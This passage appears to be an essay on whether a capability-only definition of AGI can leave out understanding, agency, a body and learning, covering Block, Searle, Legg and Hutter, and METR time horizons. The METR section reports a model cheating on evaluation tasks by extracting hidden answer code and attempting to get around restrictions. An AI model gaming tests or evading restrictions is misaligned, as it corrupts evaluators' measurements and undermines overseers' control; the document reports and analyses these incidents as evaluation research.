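The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If each atom could store one conversation, storing every 16-token conversation would use them all, because $(10^5)^{16} = 10^{80}$. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Block discusses an estimate that includes only meaningful sentences, with $10^{15}$ to choose from at each turn and 100 turns in an hour, which gives $10^{1{,}500}$ conversations.

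Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, however large the table would have to be. But McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, cites Copeland and Proudfoot, who say that Turing never offered a definition. In their view, he claimed only that in the actual world, where no such table could exist, a machine that does well in his game thinks.

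No existing model gets through long and varied conversations by storing every possible one. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, has far too little room for that, so it must work out most of its replies by some method that needs less storage.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the shorter method is a good one. Block suggested that a machine that only had to converse as well as most people might need only a modest store of conversations and some tricks. He had in mind ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning remarks back into questions. The size of the table also depends on the test, and 500 lines are enough to pass an exam made up of 500 published questions.

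Some AI researchers would amend the definition so that a system must respond sensibly without an explosive growth in its search. Block answered that they had conceded his point, because the amendment sets a condition on internal processing. He is right about the amended definition, but a capability-only definition can exclude the lookup table by limiting the time, money and storage a system may use, without mentioning how the system works internally. Employers routinely set such limits for people and software.

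McDermott is less sure that the table would be stupid. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and an automatic procedure converts it into a table of its replies to every possible input, so that no programmer thinks up any of the answers. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Block could reply that any thinking happened before the conversation began, and that the table only records it. He objects to the simplicity of the processing, and says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident.

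McDermott also points out that the table can pass only if the conversation has a fixed time limit and the judges don't compare notes, since they might notice that the same table was behind all their conversations. Real examiners can remove both conditions by running the test for longer than the system's makers expected and comparing its answers across many sessions.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about meaning, as opposed to process, is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), published a year before Block's paper. Searle was responding to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs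 could answer questions of this kind too, and some researchers took this as evidence that the programs understood the stories.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules about the form of symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

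The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several precursors to the idea. Turing wrote a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

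Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument therefore doesn't imply that a machine will fail at any task, and citing it to show that a model can't do a lawyer's job misuses it. For the same reason, good answers from a machine don't refute it. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that large language models fatally undermine the Chinese room argument, but to do that, they would have to differ from the room in some way other than their answers.

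Searle had already presented the argument at several universities, and he answered the objections he had met there. These four are about what would have to be added to the man in the room, or what the room is supposed to prove:

- **The systems reply.** The man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and it is the whole system that understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.
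- **The robot reply.** Put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle answers that some of the symbols reaching him could come from a camera, and some of those he hands back could move a leg, without his knowing either fact.
- **The brain simulator reply.** Make the program copy the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man reproducing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and he thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.
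- **The other minds reply.** We know that other people understand only from their behaviour. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, which is a separate question from how we know it.

A fifth reply combines the robot, the simulated brain and humanlike behaviour in a single system. Searle concedes that it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute a mind to this robot if we knew nothing more about it. He would stop doing so on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. He also accepts the reply that engineers might one day build a machine with whatever causal powers brains have, since he is arguing against the claim that a program is enough by itself for a mind.

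The systems reply is stronger than Searle allows, because the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't establish that the whole system fails to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of a person's neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce an understanding of English, and they would be wrong. But the thought experiment doesn't show that the room understands Chinese, and Searle has a point when he complains that the systems reply simply assumes it does.

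The encyclopedia also notes that Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, which the 1980 argument doesn't directly support. Someone might hold that running a program can produce understanding without consciousness. A critic who says a model doesn't "really" understand should therefore specify whether the model lacks experience or something else.

### What a machine's history adds

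Maudlin argues, against Chen and his co-authors, that anyone judging a machine's behaviour should consider how the machine came to exist. His objection is partly about process and partly about evidence. We draw a different conclusion from a person's correct answers if we learn that the person had a phone. He wrote on Daily Nous that he would find the inference from behaviour to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so his objection isn't to silicon itself.

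A calculation shows how much the background can matter. Suppose a candidate translates 18 of 20 French sentences correctly. People who know French manage this 90 per cent of the time and people who don't manage it 1 per cent of the time. If we started with even odds that the candidate knows French, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.99$$

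With a translation app, people who don't know French might also succeed 90 per cent of the time. The probability then stays at 0.5, because the result is equally likely whether or not the person knows French.

For a language model, the counterpart of the phone is often training material that contained the question or something close to it. This greatly weakens the evidence from an old bar exam, but it weakens the evidence from a problem written yesterday much less. Maudlin's point about background knowledge is therefore a good reason to choose different tests, but not to disregard tests altogether.

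Maudlin goes further, though. When another commenter asked whether outputs alone could ever be good enough for him to count a very different system as intelligent, he replied that of course they couldn't, and cited the look-up table. He considered the objection that the table would be larger than the universe, and answered that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute, and the table can't establish it because the models aren't tables.

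Maudlin also says that we attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something appropriately similar to what we do, though he concedes that we don't know how we do it. Until somebody specifies which similarities matter, using this standard to exclude a language model risks excluding Block's Martians too.

### Approximation, simulation and "as if"

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse people who say AGI has arrived of confusing "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation" with general intelligence. They point out that cognitive psychologists have long known that different processes can produce similar behaviour. They also argue that benchmarks leave out the context of real work, and that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations. They are unimpressed by models' proofs of some of the open problems left by the mathematician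 Paul Erdős, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these results mostly reflect rapid searching and recombining of known techniques. They add that some of the problems were open because few people had looked at them.

A capability-only definition doesn't disqualify a system for being an approximation. A weather forecast is an approximation too, and its users care about how often it is wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the approximation breaks down when circumstances are new or uncertain. Examiners can test this claim because it is a prediction about performance.

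They also claim that similar behaviour gives no insight into whether the underlying processes support judgement or reliable generalisation. Their own best evidence, the comparison of how people and models rated news sources, suggests otherwise. The models were more confident than people when the evidence was thin, and this difference in behaviour revealed a difference in how the two reached their judgements. Behaviour is much better evidence about process when a test includes cases where good and bad processes give different answers, rather than only cases where they give the same one.

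Feser thinks no behavioural test could be good enough, because such a test can't distinguish intelligence from a clever simulation of it. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal will count pyrite as gold. Feser argues that computers respond to the physical form of a word such as "love", not to the concept. Their output can be convincing because form and meaning usually go together, but they make mistakes when the two don't match. He thinks more training only makes the simulation more convincing, just as the magicians Penn and Teller can improve their illusions without ever doing real magic.

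The example of gold supports more testing. Buyers check gold's density and how it reacts to acid, and pyrite fails those tests. They don't look inside it for an essence. The example of magic is closer to what Feser means, because he regards his claim as a conceptual truth, not as the best explanation of some evidence. That makes his position consistent, but it also makes it irrelevant to questions about capability, since a program that only simulates playing chess still wins the game. One commenter on his blog asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence, so that computers will never produce it, but Feser's post doesn't name one.

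Salvaggio criticises functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. His description fits the view that Block attacked better than functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists define a mental state by the causal role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist can therefore look inside the look-up table, find nothing that plays the role of a belief or an inference, and conclude that the table isn't intelligent. In a passage Feser quotes, Chen and his co-authors call intelligence a functional property, and they use behaviour as evidence of it. Salvaggio's complaint that engineers design models to produce the signs of thought is therefore about that evidence.

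His examples of behaving "as if" are of two sorts. He says that current systems don't even behave as if they know the law in the ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth. If a model cites a case without checking that it exists, a client can lose in court, so a capability test should detect the problem. But he also asks how a model could write about police brutality as if it had felt a baton in its back. Skill can't supply that experience, and most people haven't had it either. Readers may care a great deal whether an account comes from a witness, but being a witness isn't part of general intelligence.

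### New problems and "what if" questions

People who think current models qualify as AGI can answer the charge of approximation by pointing to models' success on unpublished problems. A model can't have memorised the solution to such a problem, so the best explanation of its success, they say, is that training has given it some internal structure that matches the problem's. This argument is good when the problem is really new, but weaker when it is an old problem with different names and numbers, as an unpublished exam question may well be.

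Chen and his co-authors also set a modest standard for a "world model", an internal representation of how things work. In a passage that the philosopher Ali Hasan quoted on Daily Nous, they write that it requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. For example, someone who has memorised a railway timetable can tell you when the 8:15 arrives, but someone with a model of the railway can also predict whether you would still make your connection if the 8:15 were cancelled and the next train skipped two stops.

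Hasan pointed out that this standard conflicts with the Chinese room argument, and that the academics don't address the conflict. The man in the room could answer "what if" questions about railways without knowing that they were about railways. So the standard can't prove Searle wrong, because it assumes that correct answers are enough for understanding.

It works well as a test of process, though, because the look-up table would have to be impossibly large. If ten trains can each run or be cancelled, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, versions of the timetable. With thirty trains there are more than a billion. A system that answers correctly across a random sample of these is very unlikely to have stored them all.

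### Experiments on process

The simplest way to apply this idea is to change known problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics and wrote two new versions of each. The original method still worked on the simple version, but for the hard version they altered the wording slightly so that it didn't. On the hard versions, accuracy fell by 16.49 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of the mistakes came from applying the original method where it no longer worked.

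The drop partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Pure memorisation would have caused a much larger drop, since the old answers were wrong for all the altered problems. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder, and students who had practised the originals would probably have lost marks too. Both models are now old, so the figures can't be applied to Astra, but anyone can repeat the test with new problems.

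A second experiment shows that a system can predict accurately through a shallow process. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position well. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law of gravity would have explained all the orbits, but the formulas they recovered made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning the law behind them. It was a small network built for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that large language models have the same defect. But it illustrates why "what if" questions should be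 of several kinds, since questions about future positions alone would have suggested that the network understood the physics.

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They broke its internal activity into roughly interpretable components and traced how these affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced those components with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

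This is good evidence because the model's makers could replace the Texas step, and a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would have no such step. On this question, at least, the model combined two facts. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't support a general claim that the model reasons this way.

The same researchers looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrongly described carrying the one, as children are taught to do. This is a problem for Turing's comparison with an oral exam, in which the examiner asks a student to explain an answer. A model may learn to explain its answers separately from learning to produce them, so examiners learn more by changing the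 question than by asking how the model answered it.

None of these experiments would change Searle's or Feser's mind. Both could accept that the model has a Texas component and say that it is one more symbol without meaning. The experiments are evidence only about whether a model's answers come from a process that will also work on other questions.

### A separate condition or an explanation

One way to treat understanding in a definition of AGI is to make it a separate condition, which a machine could fail even if it did everything a person can do. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it should say what would count as evidence of understanding. If no output could count, then benchmark results are irrelevant to the dispute, and a critic can't cite a model's errors, such as mislabelling a possum, as proof that it lacks understanding.

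The other way is to treat understanding as an explanation of performance. The definition then leaves understanding out, but a judge still investigates it, because how a system gets its answers affects how far the judge can trust its results to extend beyond the test. Suppose two systems each answer 90 per cent of 500 published tax questions correctly, one by recalling similar questions and the other by applying the rules. If Parliament then changes the rules in April, the first system will still give last year's answers. It would therefore not meet a capability-only definition that requires competence at tax work and not just at those 500 questions, even though the definition doesn't mention understanding.

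## Deciding whether agency and a body can be left out

A system could apply this April's tax rules perfectly and still do nothing until somebody asked it to. Critics who say that AGI needs agency sometimes mean that a system should start things itself, but they also use the word for two other abilities. A woman who owns a bakery might show all three:

- Choosing goals. She decides to stop selling bread and open a café, though nobody suggested it.
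- Carrying out a long task. Her accountant asks for a full stocktake, and she finishes it in three days without help.
- Keeping sound judgement. She runs the business for a year in which flour doubles in price and her best baker leaves.

A person can have some of the abilities involved in agency without the others. A shop owner's assistant might be better than she is at stocktaking and have no wish to decide what the shop sells. Definitions of AGI also treat these abilities differently. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which means at least doing long tasks without much help, whereas Levels of AGI grades autonomy on a separate scale. When Jensen Huang conceded that 100,000 agents couldn't build Nvidia, he was talking mostly about judgement.

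### The oracle argument

Chen and his co-authors concede that today's models don't form their own goals, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, and so a model doesn't need to act unprompted to count as intelligent.

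A capability-only definition of AGI can leave out the requirement that a system choose its own goals. The definition concerns what the system can do, which is different from what it wants to do.

The imagined oracle is a poor guide to existing models because it is never wrong. If someone connected it to a short program that asked "What should happen next?", carried out the answer, reported the result and asked again, the two together could run the bakery as well as anyone could. A perfect oracle would therefore already have the knowledge and judgement that long tasks need, and would lack only a few lines of code to keep prompting it. Engineers have put existing models into harnesses that work much like this, and the resulting agents still fail at many long tasks, so a lack of prompting can't explain those failures.

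Someone using an oracle, a system that only answers questions, does some of the thinking by deciding what to ask. If a baker never wonders whether her supplier has billed her twice, she won't ask, even if the oracle could have answered correctly. She would expect a bookkeeper to notice without being asked. A definition can cover this ability by including tasks with a standing instruction, such as "tell me about anything wrong in these accounts".

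Will Conner, who quoted the passage in a comment, thought the academics had dismissed a serious view in a few lines. On that view, a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. The academics added that people have both intelligence and autonomy and shouldn't confuse them, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner replied that neither remark shows a system could be generally intelligent without agency.

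Conner is right about that, but "new goals" can mean two things. Suppose an agent whose job is to keep a website running finds the disk nearly full and sets out to clear old files. This is a new goal in a new situation, but it serves the goal the agent was given. An agent that couldn't form such goals would fail at any long task in which something unexpected happened. An agent that decided the website wasn't worth running would be acting on a purpose of its own, and Conner doesn't name a task that a machine would fail because it lacked such purposes.

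His objection is therefore strongest for long tasks and sustained judgement. He also says that, if the view is correct, language models can't become generally intelligent even in principle. That would follow only if "new goals" excluded the kind of goals the website agent forms.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is the best-known definition of intelligence as goal-directed action, and it doesn't require the agent to choose its own goals. An agent here is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, including a person or a dog.

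One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the money they bring is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of throws, and a good player will notice this and switch to guessing two.

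Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment in the set $E$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. This weighting is their version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

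Suppose there were only two environments, a simple game with a 3-bit program and a complicated one with a 6-bit program. Their weights would be $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-6} = 1/64$.

| Agent | Reward in simple game | Reward in complicated game | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.8/8 + 0.3/64 ≈ 0.105 |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.1/8 + 1.0/64 ≈ 0.028 |

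The two agents have the same unweighted average, but the generalist's weighted sum is nearly four times as high. Deep Blue does badly for the same reason. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue could only play chess, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

The formula doesn't depend on how an agent works inside or what sort of body it has. It would score Block's tape of recorded conversations and Searle's room by the rewards they earned. In it, a robot's camera and a chatbot's keyboard are both just channels for signals.

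Action is different, because this framework defines an agent as a rule for picking an action after any history of signals. Something that never acts therefore has no score. If silence counted as an action, a silent agent would collect only the rewards that some environments give regardless of what the agent does. Legg and Hutter accept that something without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

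The oracle does have a score, because giving an answer is an action. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment always moves first and the reward determines the goal, so even an agent with the highest possible score never has to choose a purpose, though it does have to plan. In one of their environments, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest, even though climbing would let it slide down on the following turn for sixteen times the reward that resting would give on that turn.

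The formula can't settle whether Astra is AGI. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well a person would score, so the formula gives no human level to compare Astra with. They suggest that a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning programs.

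The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. If the two weights in the example were swapped, the specialist would win by about 0.127 to 0.05. Most jobs are more like the complicated game.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a more practical way to find out how much an agent can do alone. It measures a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

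1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates for tasks without good timings.
2. METR runs the agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it passes through 80.

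The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In August 2025 the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81. If the curve kept its shape at higher success rates, GPT-5 would have reached 95 per cent only on tasks of less than four minutes.

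Someone whose definition requires 80 per cent reliability should use a time horizon less than a fifth as long as the headline figure, at least for GPT-5. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than humans. At a 50 per cent horizon, an agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where trying again would have helped.

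METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can usually check the result. METR times people who know as little about the background as a new employee would, so they take longer than someone already familiar with the project.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) attributes the failures of agents at the time to trouble stringing actions together more than to trouble with any single step. The agents couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote assistant. This is a gap in capability, and a test made up of single questions would not have revealed it.

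### What the horizons of 2026 show

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The technology news site The Decoder gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and says that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. One more success or failure among those five would change their success rate by 20 percentage points. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so the "at least 16 hours" figure reflects the limit of the test more than the limit of the model.

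OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task rules out. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon then depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

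| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

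A capability-only definition gives no reason to count cheating as success. An agent that copies the expected output of a sorting program hasn't written a sorting program, and the copied output won't help it sort another list. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried, so 11.3 hours may understate its capability.

In 2026 agents sometimes took actions that nobody had requested, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by Sol to get around restrictions. But somebody had given these agents a task, and breaking a rule to finish it means choosing a method, which takes much less agency than choosing a purpose. The incidents weaken the comparison between models and an oracle that waits for questions, but they don't show that models have the kind of agency the oracle lacks.

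METR published new results on 20 November, from longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He says this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be about a tenfold increase each year. If a week is the length at which Astra succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the measure used in METR's earlier headline figures, the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is probably much shorter.

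### Judgement and ordinary work

The November results were worse on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies improve models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was a good choice.

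These tasks test judgement at one moment, but the baker needs it for a year. Much of running a business well is noticing in March that January's decision was a mistake. A direct test would take months, and the company would probably release another model before it ended. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, which is a more basic failing. That is one reviewer's opinion, but a manager would worry about an employee with this reputation.

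Companies' own records make AI agents look less capable than METR's horizons do. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which show that its agents completed on their own 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Completion rates ranged by type of work from 79 per cent for monitoring model training to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so the rise since March may not be due to the models alone.

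In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to argue that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about real work. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, even after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

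Part of this gap depends on whose working time is measured. METR times capable outsiders, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take an outsider up to two hours and 40 minutes. Even with that adjustment, the benchmark estimate would be about three times too long. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain the rest.

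Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared models with employees more directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it sets for an employee, not even the two that top its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch's employees are skilled researchers, so a model could fall short of them and still do better than a median adult.

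A definition can leave out choosing goals without requiring any less ability. It also doesn't have to mention long tasks or sustained judgement, as long as its list of tasks includes work that lasts for weeks and changes along the way. If every task on the list can be finished in an afternoon, the definition leaves out an ability that nearly everyone with a job has.

### Hawking, the alien and the brain in a vat

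Chen and his co-authors give three examples to show that intelligence doesn't need a working body. Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only from its radio messages, and they would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Chen and his co-authors think people who require a body are biased towards humans and apply the requirement only to AI.

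Conner objected on Daily Nous that Hawking was never a mind without a body, but a human being who pursued his own aims with the help of technology. Hawking had also grown up walking about and handling things, so his case doesn't show that anyone could acquire his intelligence without a body. But a capability-only definition doesn't depend on how a system acquired its abilities. Hawking is a good example under such a definition, because nobody thought his physics counted for less when he communicated it through a speech synthesiser.

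If a machine has missed something by never handling objects, the gap should show in its answers. An examiner can ask whether a wet paper bag will hold six tins of tomatoes, or which of two ladders is about to slip. Wrong answers would count against the machine under a capability-only definition, whatever their cause.

Another reason Conner gives for requiring a body is that general intelligence needs feedback from its surroundings, as when a cook tastes the soup, adds salt and tastes it again. As Conner points out, this doesn't require a human body, and many people who hold the view are willing to call some molluscs intelligent. It may not require a body at all. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the code is also responding to feedback, whereas a model that answers one question and stops is not. If feedback is what matters, the condition excludes some models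 working alone but admits agents without bodies.

Daniel Story objects that the academics chose humans as the standard, so they can't dismiss bodily skill as a merely human concern. His objection depends on counting control of one's movements as cognitive, as he does. If it is cognitive, the alien on the radio may be very intelligent, but it doesn't have general intelligence as the academics define it.

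Johnson reports another of the academics' examples, that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and humans can't. This shows that intelligence doesn't require every ability found in nature, but it doesn't answer Story, since nobody has defined general intelligence as doing what an octopus can do. A better reply would be that moving one's body isn't a cognitive task, but the academics would then have to say which tasks are cognitive.

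### What "cognitive" removes

In Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in a home it has never seen. It has to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker, guess which cupboard holds the filters and notice that the water tank is empty. It also has to walk, grip a mug and pour without spilling. Limiting AGI to cognitive tasks removes only the walking, gripping and pouring, although people often talk as if it made the whole test irrelevant.

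Someone could test the rest without a robot by having a person wear a camera and follow only the machine's instructions. The helper would have to be very literal, because most adults would fill the tank without being told and so hide the machine's failure to mention it. The machine would also have to be fast, because if it took a minute to respond to each picture, the milk would boil over even if every instruction was correct.

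A common approach, used in Brockman's spring standard, is to count only what a person can do at a computer. This excludes less physical work than it seems to, because people already fly drones and steer underwater robots from a desk. With the right equipment, a person at a computer could make coffee in somebody else's kitchen. If a model had the same remote controls and robot as that person, the robot's clumsiness could not explain a difference in their results. Anyone who uses this standard should say whether remote physical work counts.

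Under a definition based on economic value, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, physical work can't be left out just because it isn't cognitive, since plumbing and nursing are economically valuable either way.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the coffee test among proposed tests for AGI. It also cites benchmarks for robots in open environments and studies comparing the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers. But the fields in which it says people have evaluated Astra, such as browsing, software engineering and professional work, all involve tasks that can be done at a computer. A driverless car that crashes less often than people do wouldn't show that Astra can do physical tasks, because the car is a separate and much narrower system. The AGI Society makes the same point when it discusses a mathematical proof that OpenAI attributed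 to a more capable internal model. Astra can't necessarily do everything that several AI systems can do between them.

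## Deciding whether learning after training can be left out

A bookkeeper who works from home needs little more physical ability than a language model has, but she does need to learn. If her firm changes its accounting software in March, she will work slowly for two weeks and be back to her usual speed by May. She knew little about her current job when she left school, and somebody could probably teach her to be a travel agent instead. This ability to learn is much of what people mean when they call her intelligence general.

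Some people who would leave understanding and bodies out of a definition of AGI still insist on including learning after training, because a machine might match a bookkeeper at every task on a list drawn up this year and fall behind as soon as the work changed.

### Skill and intelligence

The best-known argument for putting learning first is in AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill, which is how well a system does a particular task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it gains new skills across a range of tasks. His measure of efficiency accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice.

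Imagine three lorry drivers who reverse into a loading bay equally well. One had towed trailers on a farm for years before his first lesson, another needed 300 hours of practice, and the third practised only in the bay where she took the test. On Chollet's account, none of them has shown as much intelligence as a driver who started with no experience, practised for ten hours and then reversed into a bay he had never seen.

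Chollet objected to measuring AI by skill alone. With enough data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, but that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a different task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* follows the same idea in defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize is a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to test AI systems.

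Chollet's full measure isn't capability-only, because two systems that do the same things today could get different scores depending on how they came to do them. But learning something new during a test is itself a capability, so a capability-only definition can include it among the tasks.

### The chess master who took ten years

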